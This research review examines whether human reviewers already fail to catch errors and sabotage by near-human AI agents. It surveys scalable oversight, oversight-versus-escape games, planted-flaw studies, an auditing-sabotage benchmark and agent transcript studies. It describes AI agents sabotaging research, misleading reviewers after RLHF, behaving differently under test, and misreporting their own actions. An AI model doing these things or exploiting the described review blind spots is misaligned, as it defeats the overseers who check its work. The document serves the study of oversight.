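# Whether human review already fails to keep up with near-human AI agents

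## Why human review is thought to fail against more capable AI

Human review means that a person checks a piece of work before anyone relies on it. Newspapers, accountants and software teams have worked this way for decades, and organisations that give tasks to AI agents now rely on it too. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as fixing a bug or running an experiment, using tools like a command line or a browser. At the end, a person reads through what the agent did and approves or rejects it.

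Many researchers in AI safety expect human review to fail as agents improve. They rely on the capability-gap argument, which claims that the checks that let us trust people fail once the worker is much more capable than the checker. On most professional work, the agents of 2026 are near-human, meaning that they are roughly as good as a skilled professional at the task under review, better at some parts and worse at others. They are therefore not much more capable than their reviewers. If people already miss these agents' mistakes, the capability gap may have opened earlier than expected, or the cause may be more ordinary, such as reviewers having too many changes to read in too little time.

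### What the reviewer gets, and what approval promises

The most familiar thing to review is a pull request, a change to a codebase that a programmer or an agent proposes for the team to merge. It shows the lines added and removed, usually with a short description and some test results. Reviewers have to get their knowledge of the surrounding code from elsewhere.

A transcript is the log of an agent's actions, tool outputs and messages during a task. It can be very long, and it can contain things that don't show in the final code, such as a file the agent opened or a command it ran and then reversed. Some reviewers also see the reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Others get only a final report, the agent's own account of what it did, which is the quickest to read but leaves the reviewer most dependent on the agent's honesty. The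 UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, adds two sources that specialists can use: the messages that agents send one another and a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Ordinary reviewers almost never see activations and couldn't interpret them.

A reviewer who approves a code change vouches that it does what the requester wanted, breaks nothing else, and hides nothing harmful. Tests can often show whether the change works, but ruling out hidden harm is much harder because the reviewer must have looked everywhere that matters. Few people who review a colleague's code look for sabotage, meaning deliberately wrong or harmful work that looks sound, since colleagues seldom have a reason to commit it.

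The amount of work behind a single approval has grown fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks it with a "time horizon", the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with a 50% success rate (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's figures in November (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

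Those tasks mostly have answers that a program can check. When METR staff had to judge the results themselves, such as new AI evaluations designed by models, they found none good enough to use. Results inside companies are just as uneven. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that, without help, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. However, they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

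An agent working on tasks as long as its time horizon fails half the time, so someone or something has to separate the successes from the failures. A program does this on a benchmark, but in an office the job often falls to a person. A higher success rate requires shorter tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to find the length of real tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

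### The argument, premise by premise

Employers rarely know what their workers really want, and mostly they get by without knowing. The capability-gap argument starts from how they manage it.

1. People can rely on a worker whose motives they cannot see, provided that somebody would probably notice bad work and could do something about it.
2. Among human workers, somebody usually can. Colleagues of similar ability understand the work, recognise a mistake or a fraud when they meet one, and can get the worker sacked, sued or struck off.
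3. A system much more capable than every person around it would have no such colleagues. Its checkers could not follow the work, and the system could predict where they would look.
4. Their approval would then carry little information about whether the work is sound, and trust in the system would have to rest on something else.

People can rely on work without being able to match the worker. Patients cannot check a surgeon, but other surgeons do it for them through training, licensing and inquiries after a death. The argument against human review is strongest when no human can follow the work, because then nobody can get a second human opinion. Most proposals turn to another AI system instead. The everyday version is AI-assisted review, in which a person uses an AI model to find, explain or rank possible problems. But the person then has to trust the assistant, which raises the same problem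 again unless the assistant is weaker and better understood than the agent, or has some incentive to expose problems in the agent's work.

The point about punishment is separate from the argument about capability, because weak and capable AI agents alike have no salary, licence or liberty to lose. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but that is hardly comparable to the consequences a bookkeeper considers before falsifying accounts. If fear of consequences keeps human workers honest, that protection was already missing when companies gave the first weak agents real tasks.

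The argument is about AI much more capable than its reviewers, but nobody has quantified how much more capable it must be. A near-human agent does not meet that description overall, though it may on some parts of the work. For example, it can know an obscure software library better than anyone on the team and still misjudge whether the product needed the change. Critics also reply that checking work takes less ability than producing it. If so, the gap would have to be even wider before review failed.

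Human review can fail even when an AI means no harm, because an honest mistake deep inside work that nobody follows gets through as easily as sabotage does. A system that meant harm would be worse because it could put its errors where reviewers are least likely to look.

A more direct objection is that some checks need no understanding of the work. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes it in a list of "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against research on overseeing superhuman systems. One argument for the research is that without it, nobody could make sure such systems are not writing subtly malicious code. The reply is that anomaly detectors, monitoring and lie detectors for AI could handle many of the failures. This reply has some merit, since a bank can freeze a card after an odd purchase without knowing why the customer made it. But the method works for acts that look wrong on their face,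 and a subtly wrong line in an ordinary-looking change does not. For this reason, Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum baseline for tasks in which harmful actions are obviously incriminating.

### From too little time to too little understanding

The argument comes from research on scalable oversight, a term that originally referred to a different problem but now refers to supervising systems that outperform their supervisors.

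Later authors usually trace the term "scalable oversight" to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose running example is a robot that cleans an office. A user who spent a few hours inspecting the office could say exactly how well the robot had done. Training takes thousands of trials, too many to inspect this way, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that check may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. The proposed remedies all reduce the time people spend on evaluation. For example, the robot might receive a full evaluation on only a tenth of its trials, or request one where it would learn most, and work out for itself which quick checks to trust. People in the example can tell a clean office from a dirty one but don't have time to inspect every trial. Time is also the constraint in a later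 passage on dangerous experiments, where Amodei and colleagues worry that an agent may take too many actions, or act too fast, for people to check.

Five years later the emphasis had shifted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still treats oversight of ordinary systems mainly as a matter of limited resources, but it treats oversight of artificial general intelligence as a matter of safety, because at some point people could no longer tell whether the system was serving or deceiving them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps both ideas and lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation separately from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the challenge as overseeing systems that may exceed people "in speed, scale, or domain expertise". This still combines the two problems, since speed and scale are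 matters of time and only expertise is a matter of understanding.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs, which is the definition closest to the capability-gap argument. No such systems existed to experiment on, so the paper uses "sandwiching", which builds on a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model with no expert help, and then the experts mark the result.

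Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes. One task used exam questions that required specialised knowledge the participants lacked. The other used questions about a short story of some 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had five minutes. The assistant helped on both tasks, with people scoring about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above their unaided results.

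The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions. In each group, one person working unaided did far better than the other four and also beat the model, by 84% to 57% on the exam questions and 89% to 49% on the story. The researchers reasonably left these two out of the results, since sandwiching needs people who lack something that the model has. They may still be the most interesting participants for anyone thinking about review, because the five-minute limit plainly hindered some people less than others.

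### What happens as the gap grows

Numbers for a widening gap come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and they rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's score at a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

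1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal scores give 50%. A Houdini 400 points ahead leaves the Guard with 1 chance in 11, or about 9%.

Skill at a particular game differs from general ability, which the researchers measured using scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They modelled the link between the two as a line with three stretches. Below some level of general ability, a player is very poor at the game and more ability makes no difference. Above that level, skill rises in proportion to ability until it reaches a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. This matters for the capability-gap argument because, if a reviewing task has a ceiling and the reviewer has reached it, a more capable agent gains nothing more on that task.

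The team then projected how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability. They allowed for a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and they chose the number of links that gave the Guards the best chance. Oversight succeeds only if every check in the chain succeeds, so the probabilities multiply.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Projected success at a 400-point gap |
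|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Audit a program for a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens, as the capability-gap argument predicts. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises earlier work on weak language models judging strong ones as showing that oversight is possible under some conditions but breaks down when the gap gets too large.

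In the game closest to code review, the match results are less alarming than the 10% figure, which comes from lines fitted to them. Even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half their matches against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis did win more often, but mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as intended. Among the faults that worked, those from more capable models were no harder to catch. The stronger models' advantage was therefore mainly in coding, whereas the capability-gap argument depends on an advantage in escaping notice. Engels and colleagues add that the faults were often obvious to humans.

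The Guards were AI models, so no human overseers took part, and the Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to. Chatbot Arena does not rate people, so its scores cannot show how many points separate a 2026 agent from the engineer who reviews its code.

The four games also address a harder question than most reviewers face. Taylor defines oversight as the ability to detect undesired behaviours or properties, and notes that this is weaker than scalable oversight, which concerns whether the techniques could be robust enough to train superhuman systems. A company deciding whether to merge an agent's code needs oversight in the weaker sense.

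### Four ways a review can fail

When a bad change gets past a reviewer, the capability gap is one suspect among four.

The reviewer may not understand the work. Even with enough time, the full log and every reason to care, such a reviewer would still approve the flaw, perhaps even after somebody pointed to the line. Only this failure is a capability gap in the strict sense. To detect it, researchers would hold time, motivation and information constant and vary the reviewer's expertise. If specialists catch what generalists miss, there is a gap, but an employer can close it by hiring specialists. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with people who commission software by describing it in plain language but lack the substantial expertise needed to review a large codebase. To support the capability-gap argument, researchers would need to show that even the best human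 specialists, with ample time and a complete record, miss the flaw.

Lack of time is easier to test, because researchers can give the same people longer and see whether they find more. Bowman and colleagues' story task is a clear example, since any college-educated reader of English can answer the questions after reading the whole story. Real cases are harder to classify. If a reviewer would need three weeks of study before a one-hour change made sense, the shortage could be of time or of understanding. A workable rule is to call it a shortage of time if the review succeeds when the reviewer gets as much extra time as a competent person would need to do the job from scratch.

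Reviewers can also have enough skill and time but not pay attention. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Another is boredom. Extra time does not help reviewers who would not spend it on the review. Signs of inattention include approvals that arrive faster than anyone could read the change and a detection rate that falls over a long session. Another sign is that the same reviewers start finding flaws once they know some are present, or once the interface shows them the risky lines.

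Reviewers sometimes miss a flaw because the record they see omits it, and a better reviewer with the same record would miss it too. To test for this, researchers can give top experts the partial record and average reviewers the full one. If the experts fail and the average reviewers succeed, the record was at fault. Even a complete record can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a log of good conduct in a test may reveal little about conduct elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute judges that oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on features, such as reasoning in readable text, that may not last.

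A more capable agent can make all four failures worse. It produces more to read, its work looks tidier, so reviewers are less suspicious of it, and it may be better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. The four failures still shouldn't all be called a capability gap, because their remedies differ. More reviewers, shorter queues, better displays and fuller logs can repair three of them but won't help if no human can understand the work.

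### Measuring whether reviewers catch anything

Nobody can count the flaws a review missed without knowing where they were. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues more generally that as models become harder to supervise, it becomes harder to tell whether the supervision worked. Researchers mostly get round this problem by planting flaws in work to see whether reviewers find them. Whoever plants a flaw has to be able to confirm that it is one, so these experiments expose a lack of time, attention, information or specialist knowledge well, but are poor at revealing errors that no human could recognise.

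The detection rate is the share of flawed items that reviewers flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that they flag. Judging reviewers takes both rates, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

The frequency of bad work matters just as much. Suppose agents submit 10,000 changes and 10 of them are bad. A reviewer who catches half of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will find 5 bad changes and raise about 500 false alarms (5% of 9,990), so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. At ten minutes per flag, the team spends about 84 hours to find five bad changes. Approval also gives little assurance, since the share of bad changes falls only from 1 in 1,000 before review to about 1 in 1,900 among approved changes.

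In an experiment with 100 changes, half of them flawed, the same reviewer would flag 25 flawed changes and two or three sound ones. About nine in ten flags would be right, though the reviewer is no more skilled than before. Studies with planted flaws often use a mix like this because waiting for one bad change in a thousand would take too long. Their results can therefore make a reviewer's flags look far more useful than they would be at work.

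When reviewers give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a reviewer rates a random flawed item as more suspicious than a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reviewer in the example, who answers only yes or no, would score about 0.73 if ties count as half. AUROC does not depend on how common flaws are, so it is useful for comparing studies, but it cannot be used to tell whether a team would be overwhelmed by false alarms.

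A detection rate also does not show whether the misses are independent. If an agent attempts sabotage five times and each attempt has a separate 50% chance of discovery, the chance that reviewers catch at least one is about 97%. That would often be enough, because one confirmed case is a reason to withdraw the agent. Lapses of attention may average out in this way, since a reviewer who misses one attempt because of tiredness can catch the next when rested. But a reviewer who does not understand a piece of software will miss the same kind of flaw every time, and so will colleagues with the same training, so the fifth attempt is about as likely to go unnoticed as the first.

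## Experiments on people looking for planted flaws in code

Professional developers miss many flaws in other people's code, even in short, simple programs. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 flaws in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines, including a to-do list, a stopwatch and a game of noughts and crosses. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. In the 24 reviews without AI help, developers found a median of 50% of the planted flaws.

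Most of these flaws, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match what the code did, made the programs harder to maintain. The rest were bugs, which made up 22% of the flaws in the Java programs and 36% in the Python ones. This mix resembles what reviewers raise in ordinary work. In an earlier study by Mäntylä and Lassenius, 77% of the issues concerned maintainability. Only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws in research on Chromium, the open-source browser project, cited in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021).

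In their own experiment, 146 developers reviewed a change of about 140 lines that contained one ordinary bug and one security flaw. About half (76) found the ordinary bug. For 80 developers, the security flaw was SQL injection, a textbook error that lets a user's input alter a database query. For the other 66, it was a failure to check that a quantity made sense before accepting it. Afterwards the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

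A year later, the same research group gave the hint at the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) put two flaws into a 160-line change that registers users for a web service. One wrote private data to an error log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. Of 150 developers, 33 received no special instructions. The other 117 learned before they began that the researchers were interested in security, and most also received a security checklist.

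| Planted flaw | Experiment | Found without a hint | Found with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data in an error log | 2022 | 3% | 46% |
| Outdated password protection | 2022 | 21% | 62% |
| SQL injection | 2021 | 65% | 81% |
| Unchecked quantity | 2021 | 21% | 32% |

The 2022 rows compare separate groups of people, but in the 2021 rows the same people looked twice, so their last column also includes those who succeeded on the second look.

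A hint gives a reviewer hardly any new knowledge, so the large differences found in 2022 suggest that attention was the cause. Only one developer without a hint found the problem in the error log, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the problem, while those who were interrupted were less likely to. Adding a checklist to the hint had no measurable benefit, even when the checklist was short and included only items relevant to the change.

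People aren't very reliable judges of why they missed something. Developers who weren't given a hint most often blamed a lack of knowledge for missing the outdated algorithm. But the hint roughly tripled the detection rate for that flaw, which suggests that some of them had the knowledge and didn't think to use it.

People's failure to notice the unchecked quantity is harder to explain by inattention. The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the quantity, although spotting it takes no deep expertise in security. Eight said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Ten mentioned a lack of attention and only six a lack of knowledge or experience, but all of them had just been warned that there was a vulnerability. So the failure still looks partly like a modest lack of understanding, which training could probably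 fix. In the 2022 experiment, two security engineers who tried the task during its design found both flaws.

These rates are a rough baseline for comparison when a reviewer misses an AI agent's flaw. The volunteers in the security experiments risked nothing by missing a flaw, and a team's own engineers would know their codebase better. On the other hand, a self-contained change of 150 lines is easier to review than much of the code reviewed at work. All the code in these experiments contained flaws, so they couldn't measure how often reviewers raise false alarms about sound code.

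### Reviewers with an AI critic

To improve human review, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors edited subtle bugs into the code, and other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed it. They could run the code and look things up, and they typically took about 50 minutes per item. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. After reading the unaided reviews, the researchers attributed most of the shortfall first to people writing short reviews with few comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python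 libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

The first of those causes sounds like a matter of effort or attention, and the second is a lack of understanding, which a specialist could supply. McAleese and colleagues thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models. But the comparison, if anything, put the AI at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had asked the contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, and nobody selected the bugs for being hard for people to find.

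Later work found less benefit. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the reviewers who started from a GPT-4 review also found a median of 50% of the planted flaws. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the flaws on average, so people barely added any. They kept 89% of its comments, took no less time and felt no more confident. They mostly gained a longer list of minor issues. The result probably differs from OpenAI's partly because Tufano and colleagues gave GPT-4 a one-line request, whereas CriticGPT had months of training data from people who knew where the bugs were.

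Another group of reviews in the same experiment is directly relevant to the capability-gap argument. The researchers gave these reviewers a review that listed every planted flaw and pretended that an AI had written it. The reviewers kept nearly all of the comments. Pointing to the lines should not have helped if they were unable to understand the flaws, which suggests that the trouble in the unaided reviews was mainly in finding them. This evidence is somewhat weaker if the reviewers kept the comments without checking them, as people who accept nearly everything an AI suggests may do.

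The AI reviews also led people to comment on more of the same places. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines between them, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 and stayed close to the lines GPT-4 had marked. A second human reviewer is useful mostly for looking where the first did not. If both start from the same AI review, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the second reviewer will help less than the team expects.

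Companies have adopted AI reviewers anyway. An industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), found that developers acted on many automated comments but that pull requests took longer to close. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that one reason to automate review is that the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows what people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, said that an AI reviewer covers all of OpenAI's internal pull requests and named developers' over-reliance on it as a new risk.

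### Programs that learned to pass review

People planted the flaws in all of these experiments, whereas *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied errors that a model made without being asked to. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which might teach it to look right instead of being right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs written for 250 coding problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Because a pilot had shown that the students relied on a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a substitute for human approval. Training barely made the programs more correct, but the share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6%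 to 47.9%.

The share of wrong programs the students caught fell from about 70% to about 52%. Even that slightly overstates their detection, because the researchers counted a student who was exactly 50% confident in a wrong program as having rejected it. The students' overall error rate, which includes rejecting correct programs, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so inattention is a poor explanation. Lack of time is a plausible explanation, because they used nearly all of their ten minutes. But no one was given longer, such as an hour, and no professional programmers took part, so the experiment cannot separate lack of time from lack of understanding. It also doesn't show people being outmatched by a better programmer, because the model had about 7 billion parameters and was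 far weaker than the agents of 2026.

Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect is now in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, examined the code behind that paper and found serious problems, mainly in a second task in which the model answered questions about long stories. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text, and the reward model never saw the stories at all. A model trained this way can't learn to be right, so it would be unsurprising if it learned to be persuasive instead. When the critics restored the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had produced no improvement. The original paper's first author defended leaving out the stories on the grounds that this matched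 earlier work in which human judges hadn't seen the whole text either.

The critique is less damaging to the coding result. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have pushed the model towards dense programs that are hard to read. But the critics did not retrain the coding model or repeat the human reviews. As a check, Wen and colleagues had also trained models with a reward for full correctness, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The students did accept more bad programs from the model after its training. It is uncertain how often training without these faults would produce such programs.

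### Reviewing whole research projects

An eye-tracking experiment suggests that developers review code no less carefully when it is labelled as AI-written, at least when they are being observed. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners from 20 organisations four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but labels credited some passages to an AI tool. Reviewers spent more time looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% more where the code was complex, and their eye movements suggested that they read them no less thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but didn't score who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped reviewers find more faults.

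Files of 77 lines are much smaller than the projects that agents now work on. Auditing Sabotage Bench, a benchmark published in 2026, comes closer because it asks auditors to judge whole machine-learning research projects. Its creators worried that a misaligned AI might sabotage the safety research that people hope to hand over to it. They took nine codebases from existing papers and prepared an honest version of each that reproduced a main finding, along with one or two altered versions in which the finding came out differently.

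Each auditor received a paper and a codebase, which had a 50% chance of having been altered. The auditor then gave a probability of sabotage and a ranked list of five proposed fixes, so the benchmark measures both suspicion and the ability to locate the flaw. Human auditors had 15 minutes to read the paper and 1 hour 45 minutes with the code. They could run experiments, use AI models and consult a finished audit by GPT-5.2. No group of people worked without AI, so the results don't show what people would have found alone or whether the help improved their judgement.

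| Auditor | AUROC | Flaw in first proposed fix | Flaw in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |

The human auditors' scores were higher for an altered codebase than for an honest one about two times in three. The gap between their AUROC of 0.68 and the model's 0.77 probably overstates the model's advantage. The auditors used the probability scale in different ways, which lowers a pooled AUROC even if each person ranks the codebases well. Suppose one auditor gives an honest codebase 60% and an altered one 90%, while a second gives 20% and 40%. Both rank their own pair correctly, but the pooled scores put the first auditor's honest codebase above the second's altered one, and AUROC drops from 1 to 0.75. A single model's scores avoid this problem because they all come from the same scorer. Locating the flaw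 doesn't depend on the scale, and people and Gemini did about equally well at it, both missing the flaw in their first five guesses nearly half the time.

Auditors did noticeably better on formal errors (mistakes in the code or mathematics) than on bad design choices, such as an unsuitable setting or choice of data. Gemini's first five fixes almost always covered the formal errors. For four of the design flaws, every auditor, human or AI, included the flaw in its first five fixes less than 20% of the time. A formal error conflicts with something the auditor can consult, such as the formula in the paper, so careful reading is often enough to find it. A design choice that is sensible in one experiment may ruin another, so to judge it the auditor has to predict how the experiment would have turned out with a different choice, or run it again.

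That prediction was hard even for the researcher who made the alterations, who wanted to change the findings and knew the projects well. Most of the first attempts left the findings intact. An auditor with two hours is in a much worse position to guess which of dozens of choices mattered. Ordinary programming has a similar divide. In a poll described in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors in AI-written code easy to deal with, but struggled to diagnose misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases.

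Much of the remaining difficulty came from flaws that nobody had planted. Real research code is full of bugs, strange patterns and questionable decisions, and the honest versions kept them. Finding one makes an auditor more suspicious of an honest codebase, and in an altered codebase the auditor may use one of five guesses on it. The eight developers in 2021 who mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability made a similar mistake. People, Gemini and GPT-5.2 mostly put the probability that a codebase had been altered above 50%, although only half of the codebases had been. A team that treated 50% as the threshold would therefore have raised false alarms on honest work. Claude Opus 4.6 often stayed below 50% even when one of its proposed fixes was correct.

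Auditors often found it easier to spot something odd than to decide whether it was deliberate. Intent matters a great deal to someone investigating a misaligned model, but less to a team that only wants to know if a result is right, because an honest mistake can spoil the result just as much. The rates at which auditors located the flaw are more useful to such a team, and 54% is low for a reviewer who has read the paper, run the code and received an AI audit.

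Lack of time probably explains much of the auditors' poor performance, though a capability gap seems to have played some part with the design flaws, which they didn't fully understand. The auditors said that two hours wasn't much and that they relied heavily on AI models just to understand the code. Reproducing a machine-learning paper from scratch usually takes far longer than that. Giving specialists a week with the same codebases would test this explanation. Lack of information may have contributed too. The auditors had the finished code, whereas someone overseeing an agent at work could also see its failed attempts and the results it left out.

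Nine codebases are too few for fine comparisons. Each has one or two altered versions, so the benchmark contains between 9 and 18 altered codebases. If each counts equally, one altered codebase accounts for between 6 and 11 percentage points, more than the difference between people's 38% and Gemini's 42%. Nine adapted papers also cannot represent machine-learning research in general, let alone a new project that an agent carries out from start to finish, which would have no published result to compare with.

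The human auditors also faced only flaws devised by other researchers, who could retry each alteration until it worked. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also made alterations, but only AI models audited those. Against Claude's alterations, the stronger set, the best AUROC was 0.80. The best auditors identified the flaw with their first guess in 68% of cases and within five guesses in 73%, so Claude's flaws were easier to locate than the human ones.

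## Experiments on people checking agent transcripts and reasoning

The auditors in the sabotage benchmark saw finished code without the history behind it. A transcript supplies that history, but in experiments so far, people who had one still missed many of the agent's mistakes. Better displays made checking faster and people more confident, but helped them much less in judging whether the agent's answer was right.

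### Three studies of a browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Users can edit the agent's plan before work starts, watch the browser live, take over at any point and read a description of every action afterwards. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

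In the first study, participants supervised three everyday tasks at once. The researchers graded the final results, including any corrections participants had made. They graded generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the basket | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 |
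| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The family in the aquarium task has two adults and children aged five and two, and plans four visits in a year. The saving is four times the family's daily ticket price, minus the price of the passes. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price, so it used an estimate. Any error in that estimate is multiplied by four, so a guess that is $5 too high for one child makes the saving $20 too high. A person who rechecks the multiplication will not find the error.

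Three of the six people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and each of the three wanted to handle this differently. Only two participants in the whole study noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. One noticed because the agent mentioned it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

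Spotting a guessed ticket price takes no expertise. Participants found the transcript long and repetitive, and they had two other tasks to look after, so a lack of time or attention explains these misses better than a lack of understanding. The request also caused some of the trouble because it omitted the day of the visit and where the family lived.

The one failed pizza order had a different cause. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two items. Reading the log more closely would not have helped, because the log was wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a related problem in coding agents, which sometimes claim in their final reports to have taken actions that are not in the log.

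The second study tested whether shorter summaries would help. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, came back to a finished task and judged whether the answer was right. They saw one of three summaries, with the full transcript beside it:

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The Citation summary was a short text that justified the answer, with links to screenshots.
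- The Specification was a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, followed by a list of assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The best and worst designs differ by only six judgements on wrong answers. Each design also used different tasks, so the Flowchart may have had harder ones. People who used the Specification took longer and went back to the full transcript more often, so the checklist may have helped partly by making them look for longer.

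For the third study, the researchers recruited 12 new people and built an interface around the Specification. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the matching lines and screenshots in the transcript. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary transcript. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

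### What 12 people can establish

The researchers reported their results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the ordinary variation between observations:

g = J × (new average − old average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, pooled across the two conditions, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when people correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference of −41 seconds is about −0.67 standard deviations, which becomes −0.65 after the correction.

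| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one.

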